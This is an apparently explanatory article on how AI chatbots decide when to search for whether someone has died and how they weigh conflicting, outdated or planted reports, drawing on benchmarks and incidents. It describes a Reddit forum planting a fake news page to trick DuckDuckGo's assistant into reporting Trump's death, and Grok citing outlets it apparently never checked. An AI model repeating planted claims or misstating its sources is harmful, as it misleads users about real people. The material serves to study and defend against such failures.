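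The retest shows that stale data can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's decision to search was inconsistent. A Slashdot reader got correct answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on the afternoon of January 3. Marcus also found the problem gone within hours and assumed that OpenAI had patched it. The companies don't disclose how their products decide to search, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT's decision varied by chance or OpenAI changed it. Wired's phrase is accurate only for a model without search, and the free version of ChatGPT had search, as did the competitors that got the answer right.

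Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore used less computing power on it, and the answer may have been based on old data. This is a bad way to handle news about people. The capture of a president, or the murder of a healthy man of 31, will seem implausible when judged against information that predates it, so such a filter reduces the computing power used on the questions that most need a search.

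### Rules, routers and the model's own choice

A developer can leave the decision to a fixed rule, to a router or to the model itself, and a product can combine them.

A fixed rule is a line of code that starts a search whenever a condition holds, such as the message containing the word "died". Checking the condition takes no noticeable time or money, but a keyword rule misses any wording the developer didn't think of. The simplest rule is to search every time, which makes users wait for a search even when they only say hello.

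A router is a separate program, usually a small classifier, that reads the message first and sends it down a path with or without search. It adds a short delay to every message but costs much less to run than the main model. It could use a prediction of how long a fact stays true as one of its signals. If the router wrongly picks the path without search, the main model may have no way to correct the mistake, because it can't search.

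The third option is to give the main model a search tool and written instructions on when to use it. The model can then search partway through an answer if it turns out to need a fact. But it has to detect that its knowledge may be out of date, and each search requires at least one more pass through the main model, the part of the system that uses the most compute.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of searching from typical commercial prices. It counts a search call as 500 generated tokens, and each token the model reads as a quarter of a generated token. Suppose an answer about whether someone is alive takes 50 tokens and a search returns 2,000 tokens of results. The answer then costs the equivalent of about 1,050 generated tokens with the search and 50 without it, a roughly twentyfold difference that matters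 to a company handling billions of messages.

Models differ greatly in how often they choose to search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally triggered a search. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Rates were far lower in the everyday conversations that 613 people donated to the study, where ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its replies and Claude in under 3%, though these shares have risen over time.

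Amani and colleagues tested how much of the difference comes from the instructions by swapping the search rules of three OpenAI models, which they took from leaked system prompts. o4-mini searched for 634 prompts with its own rules and 478 with the more selective rules of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 prompts with its own rules and only 169 with o4-mini's, which include the instruction to "err on the side of over-browsing". A developer whose model searches too little therefore can't expect to fix this with new instructions alone.

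If a user asks for a picture of the current president, the leaked rules for o4-mini require the model to first search for who that is. A birthday message is similar because it also depends on a fact the user doesn't ask about, but none of the three sets of rules mentions deaths. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's search instructions. An unofficial comparison, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, shows that a section named "search_first" appeared near the top of the prompt in April 2026. The section applies to "any factual question about the present-day world", which includes "Is X alive?" but may not include "Write a birthday message to X", since that arguably isn't a question.

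### An audit of search decisions

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tests whether commercial products search when they need to and only then. The benchmark has 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are about facts from news articles published on November 17 and 18, 2025, which the researchers believe was after the models' training data ended. One asks which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half are about common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question has a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". Five products answered each question once with their makers' search tools and once without.

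The audit has two scores, both between −1 and 1. The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the news questions:

NAS = (aware responses − unaware responses) / number of news questions

With search available, a response is "aware" if the model searched and answered correctly. It is "unaware" if the model didn't search and either answered wrongly, abstained, or got the right answer for the wrong reason. Everything else counts as zero, including a search that led to a wrong answer. The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) covers common knowledge:

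KIS = (correct answers without a search − needless searches and abstentions) / number of common-knowledge questions

An answer counts as correct for KIS only if it also gives a reason that another language model accepts. The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash because the researchers couldn't tell when it had searched.

| Product | News questions searched | With a time cue | Without a time cue | Common knowledge searched | NAS | KIS |
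|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 98% | 82% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 99% | 77% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 62% | 66% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 34% | 2% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

Mistral Small got 38 of 39 news questions right when it searched. It didn't search for another 152, and it answered 90 of those with "not enough information", although its search tool could have supplied it. The researchers suggest that the model detected that it lacked information but didn't act on that, though it may simply abstain often.

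A time cue is a word such as "recent", "latest", "current" or "today", or a recent year. Time cues appeared in 58% of the news questions but in only one common-knowledge question, so part of what looks like a model's awareness of its own ignorance is a reaction to wording. On news questions without a cue, NAS fell to 0.58 for GPT-5 mini and 0.57 for Grok 4 Fast.

The audit has serious limits, most of which Pathirage and Srijomkwan report themselves. Their code marked Gemini as having searched in all 400 runs, whether or not it had, and they never checked the other indicators against the raw responses. The prompt told most of the products to search only for current or obscure information, but a bug kept this instruction from GPT-5 mini, one of the two that searched most selectively. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained after 64% of its searches, and in 31 of those cases it gave a reason that mentioned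 a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that the search results never reached its final answer. Most of the shortfall in KIS comes from the model that graded the reasons. Without that model's grades, the score is between 0.97 and 0.99 for the other three products in the table. The products are also old, since Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and the rest from 2025.

### Requests that assume someone is alive

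Newer models mostly get "Is X alive?" right, even though the question contains none of the audit's cue words and they might therefore be expected to answer it from memory. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) found, in a test built largely on deaths, that they do much worse when a request depends on someone being alive but doesn't ask about it.

They took from Wikidata 2,078 deaths that occurred between February and June 2026 and had a language model write two kinds of request for them. For Tony Hoare, who died on March 5, the direct question is "Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?" The indirect request asks for a few veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to an anthology on programming languages. An answer to the direct question counts as correct only if it says that the person has died. An answer to the indirect request counts as correct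 if it doesn't recommend inviting the dead person.

A model might leave Hoare out by chance, so the researchers ran every indirect request three times with search turned off. They kept a request for a model only if that model recommended the dead person all three times. They then drew 200 requests per model and ran them with search turned on. The table shows results with the search tools the companies supply. "Effort" is the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, and for some models the low setting turns reasoning off.

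| Model | Direct question, low effort | Indirect request, low effort | Direct question, high effort | Indirect request, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0% | 58.5% | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 57.5% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 54.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.0% | 58.5% | 98.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 21.0% | 30.0% | 100% | 72.5% |

At low effort, all five models missed more than 40% of the deaths when the user didn't ask about them. Qwen3.7-Max also failed on most of the direct questions at this setting, so asking "Is X alive?" doesn't reliably make every model search. The failure rates apply only to requests on which the model would have made the mistake without search, not to all requests.

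Phukan and colleagues repeated the test with one search tool for all models, which let them log every query. The prompt gave the date and the model's cutoff and told the model to search whenever a fact might have changed. Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search for 68% of the indirect requests at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right nearly four times out of five, about as often as the other models. GPT-5.4 skipped the search for 58.5% of the requests at low effort. At high effort it searched for almost all of them, with a median of 16 queries, and its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 94.5%.

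The logs show that in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths occurred because the model ran no search that could have revealed the death. It either did not search at all or looked up only other parts of the request, such as who had won a prize. More effort helped almost entirely because models then ran the missing searches.

When the researchers ran the same test on 751 people who had left office, the gap between direct and indirect requests was smaller. With the companies' own tools at low effort, the median gap was 18.7 percentage points, compared with 40.5 for deaths. The researchers suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely. But frequency alone is a poor guide to when to search, because a death, though rare for any one person, invalidates every plan that includes them.

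The wording of the query matters as well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did check on Ed Iskenderian, a maker of racing car parts who died in February 2026 at the age of 104, but it searched for his name with the words "alive 2025". All five results predated his death and described his birthday celebrations. A query with "died" or "obituary" and no year would have had a better chance of finding reports of his death.

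### Needless searches

Searching more often takes time and money, and it can also make models more likely to answer questions that have no answer. Xie and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The cost per correct response doubled, from the equivalent of 382 tokens to 765. With search, models also correctly declined fewer questions with false premises, which would include "When did X die?" about a living person. The models tested are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle irrelevant results better.

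A single search gave o4-mini much of its gain in accuracy. Accuracy peaked at about seven searches, while the rate of correct refusals kept falling. If the same holds for claims about whether someone is alive, dead or injured, one well-worded query about the person is more useful than a long series of loosely related ones.

A high search rate doesn't mean that a model runs the right searches. Amani and colleagues had a language model grade the factual accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50 on the 140 prompts where it chose to search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to search on 825 prompts, and averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without it. The grader was imprecise, since its factuality scores came within a point of the human ones only 67% of the time. Still, Sonnet 4.6 searched for most ordinary prompts with little benefit, while another Anthropic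 model, Opus 4.7, often failed to search when the person had died.

Several papers from 2026 aim to make models more selective about when to search. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) attributes needless searches to models underestimating how much they can answer without searching, and to training that rewards only the final answer, so extra searches aren't penalized. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes how models rewarded across the board for searching less cut necessary searches along with needless ones, and their accuracy falls. Its own method, like that of *SAAS* (2026), runs training questions both with and without search to find which ones the model can already answer. *SAAS* penalizes needless searches only after an earlier stage in which the model can explore freely.

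For status claims, this comparison could discourage searches that are worth making. Eighteen months after the cutoff, most men who were 80 are still alive, so a model that answers "alive" from memory is right about them, and the comparison would label those searches needless. But the model can't tell in advance which men have died. The penalty for searching should depend on the risk that the answer had changed, not on whether a particular man turned out to be alive.

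Prompting has a similar weakness. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that prompts against unnecessary tool calls also suppress necessary ones. They argue that models' internal states already indicate when a tool is needed, but the models fail to act on this signal. Their method, Probe&Prefill, uses the signal and cut tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss in accuracy. It should help with tasks like long calculations, where the difficulty is visible in the request. But a model has no information about a death after its training cutoff, so an internal signal can at best reflect that the person was old or ill.

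### A search rule for status claims

A developer can instead calculate the risk outside the model. The following rule uses the person's age, the time since the cutoff and the wording of the request.

1. **Check whether it matters.** If the answer would be the same whether or not the person had died or been hurt, don't search for their condition. "Which plays did he direct?" is an example.
2. **Look for signs of trouble.** If the user mentions or hints at an attack, accident, illness, arrest, disappearance or rumor of death, always search. Such reports go out of date within days, so age is irrelevant.
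3. **Estimate the risk.** Otherwise, take the chance of death since the model's latest evidence about the person from a life table. Convert it to odds and multiply by a likelihood ratio for the wording: 20 if the user asks whether the person is alive, and 1 if the request merely assumes it.
4. **Compare it with the cost.** Search if the resulting chance is above 1/N, where N is the number of searches the developer would accept to prevent one error.

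The ratio of 20 is the same guess as before. If N is 200, the threshold is 0.5%. The table applies the rule 18 months after the cutoff to Arthur Penhale, the invented actor who was 80 at the cutoff, and to Owen Tarrick, an invented novelist who was 35.

| Request | Chance of death from age | Ratio for wording | Resulting chance | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a birthday message to Arthur Penhale." | 8.5% | 1 | 8.5% | Yes |
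| "Write a birthday message to Owen Tarrick." | 0.39% | 1 | 0.39% | No |
| "Is Owen Tarrick alive?" | 0.39% | 20 | 7.3% | Yes |
| "Was Owen Tarrick hurt in the crash?" | not needed | not needed | not needed | Yes, by step 2 |

None of the four contains a time cue from the audit. Step 2 would also have triggered a search for Wired's question about Maduro, however implausible it sounded.

If a request only assumes that a man is alive, and the model searches once the chance that he has died reaches 0.5%, it will start searching about a month after the cutoff if he was 80, after five to six months if he was 60, and after a little under two years if he was 35. A developer who would accept 1,000 searches to prevent one error would start checking the 35-year-olds after four and a half months.

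A request for recommendations may not name anyone, so the system has to apply the rule to the people in its draft answer. This matters more as the list gets longer. If a model suggests five men who were 80 at the cutoff, and each has an 8.5% chance of having died since, the chance that at least one is dead is 1 − 0.915⁵, or about 36%. The system also has to check every replacement, which is why Phukan and colleagues warn that verifying everything quickly becomes expensive.

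Like the confidence threshold for answering, the rule misses a sudden death that the user doesn't know about. For example, it would miss Charlie Kirk's death if a user who hadn't heard the news asked about him the day after his murder. No threshold based on age can fix this without triggering an unreasonable number of searches.

A list of recent deaths could help decide when to search. The 2,078 deaths that Phukan and colleagues collected cover five months and include only people with an English Wikipedia article. A computer can check a name against a list of that size in well under a second, without a web search. The developer could update the list every hour and check every person named in a request or draft answer against it, whatever their age. The researchers didn't test this, and it would miss injuries, the deaths of obscure people and deaths in the last few minutes. A match should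 trigger a search instead of going straight into the answer, because the person on the list may be someone else with the same name.

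## Weighing reports that conflict or are false

When search results conflict or are false, a chatbot can reject a true report of a death or repeat an invented one. After Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, Grok rejected true reports of his death. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search engine repeated an invented report and told users that Donald Trump had died.

### A real death taken for a joke

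Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users of the social network X who tag it in posts. On September 10, 2025, a gunman shot Charlie Kirk in the neck at an event at Utah Valley University. As videos of the shooting spread on X, a user asked Grok whether Kirk could have survived. Grok replied that Kirk "takes the roast in stride" and "survives this one easily". When another user pointed out the neck wound, Grok called the footage "a meme video with edited effects", according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*.

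In another reply, Grok noted that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still described it as a meme and apparent "satirical commentary on reactions to political violence". More searching would not have prevented this error, because the reply already contained the confirmation.

Grok later wrote that Kirk was dead and that official statements had confirmed it. According to the technology site Futurism, it wrote the next morning that he was "alive and active as of today" and that the news was probably a meme. Engadget reports that by that morning Grok was describing Kirk as dead, though it still mentioned an "unrelated" meme video. Both accounts can be true because Grok writes each reply separately, so a correction to one user need not affect its reply to the next. CBS News found a dozen Grok posts from the day after the killing that described Kirk as alive.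 Other posts gave a false date for the killing, or described reports of the death as conflicting after officials had confirmed it.

Perplexity's account on X made the same mistake. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) reports that on September 11 the account told a user that "Charlie Kirk is still alive" and that the user's post contained misinformation. In a post it later deleted, the account called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that someone had fabricated a White House statement on the death. A Perplexity spokesperson told CBS News that the bot lacked the company's latest improvements, and the company removed the bot from X.

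In its denial on September 11, Grok wrote that Fox, CNN and the New York Times showed "no such event", but this doesn't prove that it had checked them. NewsGuard found that Grok also cited CNN, the Times and Fox News when it named Michael Mallinson as the suspect, although none of them had reported this. Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, was in Toronto at the time. A model can name news outlets without having read them, so a developer who wants to know which sources an answer used has to check the search log.

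### A joke taken for a real death

DuckDuckGo's Search Assist writes a short answer above the search results. In June 2026, when Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance were both alive, it answered the query "when did trump die of rabies" with the date June 7. It also wrote that Vance had infected Trump and had died of rabies too.

Search Assist cited two pages, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). One was an ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which didn't mention Trump. The other was an invented story on a site called WKNA49. *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide) quotes the story, in which unnamed "sources familiar with the situation" suggest that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told Trump that a bite from Vance would give him something like superpowers. The story also calls Trump "the former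 president", though he was in office. Tom's Guide describes WKNA49 as an official news channel, which is doubtful, but the site did look like a local television station's.

The rumor came from r/poisonai, a Reddit forum with about 45,000 members who post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. A favorite claim was that Vance had died of rabies. Members wrote dozens of posts mourning him, and commenters played along, some complaining that chatbots dismissed the news as satire. A system that looked for agreement among these posts would have found many that supported the false claim.

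DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the answer and promised updates. But the feature's design made the trick easier. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist generates each answer from the sources it cites and links to one or two of them, so a single planted page can supply the whole answer. According to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026), the company's AI tools use other developers' models, mostly small ones such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano. Their training data end well before June 2026, so what they learned in training would have favored the correct answer, but the retrieved page overrode it.

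The query probably helped too, because it was worded as if Trump had died of rabies. Few genuine articles contain both his name and the disease, so the planted story had little competition. A search for "Donald Trump" alone would have returned news of a president in office. The first reports of the error date from June 25, 18 days after the supposed death. News organizations around the world would have covered a US president's death in that time, so the lack of other reports was strong evidence that he was alive. It would be very weak evidence that a retired chemist was alive, because few news organizations would cover a chemist's death.

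### How a model combines memory with retrieved text

A model's memory and the retrieved text both affect the probability of each word the model writes. The model has no built-in step for comparing the two and deciding which to believe. Researchers can estimate the strength of each influence by running the model with and without the retrieved text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the output as determined by whichever influence is stronger. Models tend to rely on memory for well-known facts and on the retrieved text when their memory is uncertain.

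This tendency causes trouble with famous people such as Kirk, because a strong memory may be out of date. Fame doesn't decide every case, though. Search Assist accepted a story that one of the most famous people alive had died. It had instructions to answer from the cited pages, and the question was worded as if the person had died.

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) defines two rates for conflicts between a model's memory and a document. The "stubborn rate" is how often a model keeps a correct remembered answer when a document contradicts it. The "persuasion rate" is how often a good document corrects a wrong memory. Search Assist gave up a correct answer about Trump too easily, while Grok kept a wrong one about Kirk for too long. A general instruction to be more skeptical would probably raise the stubborn rate and lower the persuasion rate, preventing some false reports of death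 but causing more errors in which dead people are reported alive.

Models are also more likely to accept an error if it already seemed plausible to them. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models did arithmetic problems and were then shown a wrong result. The more likely a model already was to give that result, the more likely it was to adopt it. In 99% of trials, two large Llama models accepted the wrong answer they had been most likely to give, compared with 63% to 66% for other wrong answers. If the same is true of news, a model will be more likely to believe a death hoax about a frail man of 90 than one about a healthy man of 35.

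*TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer once from memory and once with the retrieved documents, then uses two tests to decide which answer to keep. The first checks whether the retrieved answer is plausible given what the model remembers. The second checks whether the passage supports that answer to this particular question or merely makes a name prominent. The second test should catch the ABC report about the Ohio man. The first has the same weakness as Perplexity's fraud filter, because true news of a sudden death will seem implausible.

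The source of a claim also affects whether a model favors it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or thing, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to a source and measured how the model's preference shifted. Models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

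This ranking of sources makes sense for news of a death, but Schuster and colleagues could reverse it by repeating the claim from the weaker source. Forty accounts that copy one post could therefore outweigh a statement from the police. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered", even when they had no information about the sources and no basis for choosing between the tables.

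Models usually detect when documents disagree. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), they detected the conflict in about 90% of cases and matched each document to the right side in about 76%, but they only partly discounted repeated evidence. Grok's reply about the "satirical commentary" fits this pattern, since Grok mentioned the confirmations and then reached the wrong conclusion.

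### Why an unlikely death looks like satire

A healthy man of 31 has about a 1 in 180,000 chance of dying on any given day. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each day (an invented figure) that someone posts a false report of his death as a hoax or joke, and that a real death always produces such a post. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post is true are 1 to 180, or about 0.6%, so a model that dismisses a lone post as a joke will nearly always be right.

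Now suppose that a national news agency reports the death, and that the chance of an agency wrongly reporting this man's death on a given day is 1 in 100 million, again an invented figure. The odds that he has died are then 100 million to 180,000, or about 560 to 1, which is a probability of 99.8%. His death was just as unlikely beforehand, but a false report from the agency is far less likely. A model that calls such a report satire because young men rarely die has failed to account for how rarely agencies report a death falsely.

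A model can mistake real news on any subject for invention if it dates from after the training cutoff. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked recent models whether news passages were fabricated. The models labelled the invented articles as fabricated, but also nearly half of the genuine ones, which all postdated their training data. A developer who adds a fake-news filter could therefore block many true reports of deaths. Perplexity's "hypothetical scenario" may have had a similar cause.

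Celebrity deaths raise another difficulty, because the first report may come from a gossip site. In 2009, TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to call genuine articles fake when the subject is entertainment. Four models judged 1,421 genuine entertainment articles and 379 genuine articles on subjects such as politics and crime, all from the same collection.

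| Model | Entertainment articles called fake | Hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, made few such errors, with no meaningful difference between the two kinds of news. The distrust therefore occurs only in some models, and a developer can avoid it by choosing a different one.

Gossipy writing doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Lai had 50 entertainment articles rewritten in the style of hard news, DeepSeek called just as many fake, and GPT-5.2 called more fake (32%, up from 22%). In a sample of 85 errors, the most common reason was that nobody could verify a claim about someone's private life, followed by distrust of entertainment journalism in general. The first reason would be a poor one for rejecting news of a death, which relatives and officials can confirm.

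Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected half of its errors without making it noticeably worse at spotting fakes. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones. None of the models could search, and the test wasn't about deaths in particular. When Lai reran DeepSeek's 249 errors with the original prompt, DeepSeek changed its verdict on 94 of them.

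### Finding the stage at which an answer fails

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) developed TREK, a set of tools for finding out whether a chatbot's wrong answer came from its search or its reading of the results. They tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, taken from three existing benchmarks. GPT-5.4 did best, getting 70.1% right with search and 48.6% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 64.6%.

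TREK sorts failures by stage:

- Before retrieval, the model writes a bad query. DeepSeek's search for Ed Iskenderian with the words "alive 2025" would be an example.
- During retrieval, the query is good, but the search doesn't return the documents needed.
- After retrieval, the model has what it needs and still answers wrongly.

To find the stage, the program first checks whether the search results contain the pages known to hold the answer, or others with the same information. If not, a language model judges whether the queries were good enough to find them. Whether or not the search succeeded, the program then runs two more tests. It first gives the model only the right documents, and if the answer is still wrong, the model has misread them. If the answer is right, the program adds back the other documents the search found, and a wrong answer then means that those documents misled the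 model. The program's results agreed closely with human reviewers' judgments (Cohen's kappa was 0.93).

A failure after retrieval occurred in 88.9% of the 18 cases reviewed for GPT-5.4 and in all 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Failures at an earlier stage occurred in 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively. The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer can fail at several stages, and they are rough because the samples are small. Still, both models failed mainly because conflicting documents misled them, even when they had the right one.

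A model can be less accurate with poor search results than with none. GPT-5.4 got 48.6% right from memory, but only 41.0% with a service called Tavily in place of OpenAI's search, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo's ordinary search.

Models rarely failed after retrieval in Stanford HAI's test on same-day BBC stories, probably because one article was enough to answer each question. Many of the questions in TREK, from Hu and colleagues, required a model to combine several pages or choose between old and new versions of a fact. An ordinary obituary is also enough to answer a question by itself, but in the first hours after a shooting, a model more often has to combine or choose between reports, as in TREK.

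### What outdated, off-topic and false documents do

Earlier tests focused on outdated documents. HoH (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how outdated information affects models that retrieve documents, and SealQA (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected questions for which search results conflict or mislead. Hu and colleagues found that almost all the misleading documents in both sets were older than the correct ones. A model could therefore score well by always choosing the newest document, but that rule fails badly for deaths.

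They therefore built a test with fixed sets of documents. The right ones were always present, along with four kinds of distractor (documents that point to a wrong answer):

- Outdated documents had been correct at an earlier date.
- Off-topic documents answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world, and were often newer than the right ones.
- Republished documents were outdated ones with a new date.
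- Fabricated documents were copies of the right ones with names or other details changed.

The table shows how GPT-5.4-mini did as the mix got harder while the amount of text stayed roughly the same. "Sources visible" means that the model could see the documents' web addresses, and the altered documents had suspicious ones (one was totally-real-news.info).

| Distractors | No remedy | Reranking | Filtering | Structured evidence |
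|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – | – | – |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Outdated and off-topic | 55.6% | 54.9% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| All four kinds, sources visible | 43.1% | 40.3% | 57.6% | 35.4% |
| All four kinds, sources hidden | 34.0% | 33.3% | 43.1% | 34.7% |

Outdated documents alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by about 6 points, and the full mix with hidden sources lowered it by almost 37. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, lost about as much. Hu and colleagues always added republished and fabricated documents together, so the results don't show which lowered scores more.

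The models judged documents largely by their web addresses and dates. When the researchers swapped the web addresses of correct and altered documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated documents lowered it by 7.3 points. A case like the rabies story is therefore especially dangerous, because the address wkna49.com looks like a local station's.

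Of the three remedies, only filtering helped against altered documents. A model first screens each document for relevance, fit with the question and reliability, and only those that pass go to the model that writes the answer. This raised accuracy by 14.5 points when sources were visible and by 9 when they were hidden, but lowered it by 2 to 3 points when there were no altered documents. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can assess evidence better than they do by default, but need to be instructed to do so.

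Reranking orders the documents by how well they match the question in subject and time, and altered documents can easily match on both. The structured method extracts a candidate answer, a date and a source from every document and compares them in one list. It lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 35.4% when sources were visible, possibly because the false claims stay in the list and look as credible there as the true ones.

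### Why the newest source can be wrong about a death

Trusting the newest source works for officeholders, because each new prime minister replaces the last, but it is less reliable for deaths, because the newest reports can be hoaxes. In late August 2025, Trump had no public events for six days after a televised cabinet meeting, and a rumor spread that he had died. According to PolitiFact, one post by a diplomatic correspondent who didn't believe anyone had seen him that day got 33.9 million views, and Google searches for "is Trump dead" peaked at 3 a.m. on August 30. The hashtag "Trump dead" appeared about 104,000 times on X, as eNCA's *Trump health misinformation swirls despite denial* reports, and the rumor persisted after Trump denied it in person. Before he reappeared, the newest posts about him were about his death, while the last good evidence that he was alive was several days old.

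Websites can also repost old pages with new dates. If a website reposts an obituary from 2019 this way, a model may report that the person died last week. A reposted interview makes a dead person look alive. Hu and colleagues simulate this problem with republished documents.

Shared names cause another kind of error. When a man with the same name as an actor dies, his obituary may be newer than anything about the actor and be mistaken for the actor's. Checking whether the page is reliable won't catch the mistake, because the obituary is accurate but about someone else. This happens more often with common names.

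Early casualty reports are often mistaken. In January 2011, a gunman shot the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona, and NPR and other outlets reported that she had died, but she survived. For a short time the newest reports were wrong, and a website that copied them late could have repeated the error after it had been corrected. Reports can also change in the other direction, when someone first listed as wounded dies in the hospital.

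A developer can't simply have the model prefer older sources either, because it would then miss new deaths. The model needs information on when the event in each document took place, who first reported it and how that person knew.

### A procedure for reading sources

The following steps are instructions for applying this once a model has searched. They are untested on deaths, but the first three remove or merge documents before the model writes its answer, which is how filtering worked in TREK.

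1. Match the person. Compare age, occupation, place and relatives as well as the name, and drop every document about someone else. This would have removed the ABC report about the Ohio man.

2. Separate the date of the event from the date of publication. An article from today about an interview in 2024 shows only that the person was alive in 2024. If a page doesn't say when something happened, treat the date as unknown.

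3. Count origins instead of pages. Trace each claim to whoever first made it. Pages that share the same wording, cite one another or rely on the same post count once. A Wikipedia article that cites a newspaper adds nothing to the newspaper's report.

4. Look for confirmation from someone in a position to know, such as the family, an agent, the hospital or the police. Check that the statement is genuine, because impostors exist. The rumor about Mallinson came from an account that posed as a Fox station in Reno, according to Futurism. If there is no confirmation, search once more with a query that doesn't assume the death.

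5. Decide, or report the disagreement. A confirmed death outweighs any number of later pages in the present tense. A verified public appearance after the supposed date of death refutes the report. If neither exists, tell the user who reported what and when, and what remains unconfirmed.

Under these rules, Grok would have accepted Kirk's death as soon as officials confirmed it, however unlikely it seemed. Search Assist should have answered that Trump was alive, because the claim that he had died had a single origin, no confirmation and no coverage elsewhere. In the hour when only TMZ had reported Jackson's death, a chatbot could have said that TMZ was reporting it and no one else had confirmed it.

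### Five documents about one actor

Arthur Penhale, the invented stage actor from the earlier example, was 80 in June 2026, when the model's knowledge ends. On December 10, 2027, a user writes, "I heard that Arthur Penhale died. Is that true?" This time the model can search, and it finds five documents.

| | Source | Published | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Funeral home in Leeds | December 4 | Arthur Penhale, a retired bus driver, died on December 2, aged 74. |
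| B | Local newspaper in Cornwall | December 7 | The actor's daughter says that he fell at home on December 5 and is in the hospital. |
| C | Celebrity news site | December 9, morning | "Stage legend Arthur Penhale has died." The article names no source. |
| D | News aggregator | December 9, evening | The text is the same as in C, with a link to it. |
| E | Theater magazine | December 10 | Penhale "is rehearsing" a new play. A note at the end dates the interview to 2024. |

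A model that relied on the newest source (E) would answer that he is alive and working, while one that followed the majority (A, C and D) would answer that he is dead.

The procedure removes A at the first step because the age and occupation are wrong. The dates then show that E is evidence only for 2024, and that the latest event with a named witness is the fall on December 5. C and D have the same origin. The daughter's statement in B confirms the fall and hospital stay, but nobody has confirmed the death. A second search for a statement from the family or his agent finds nothing.

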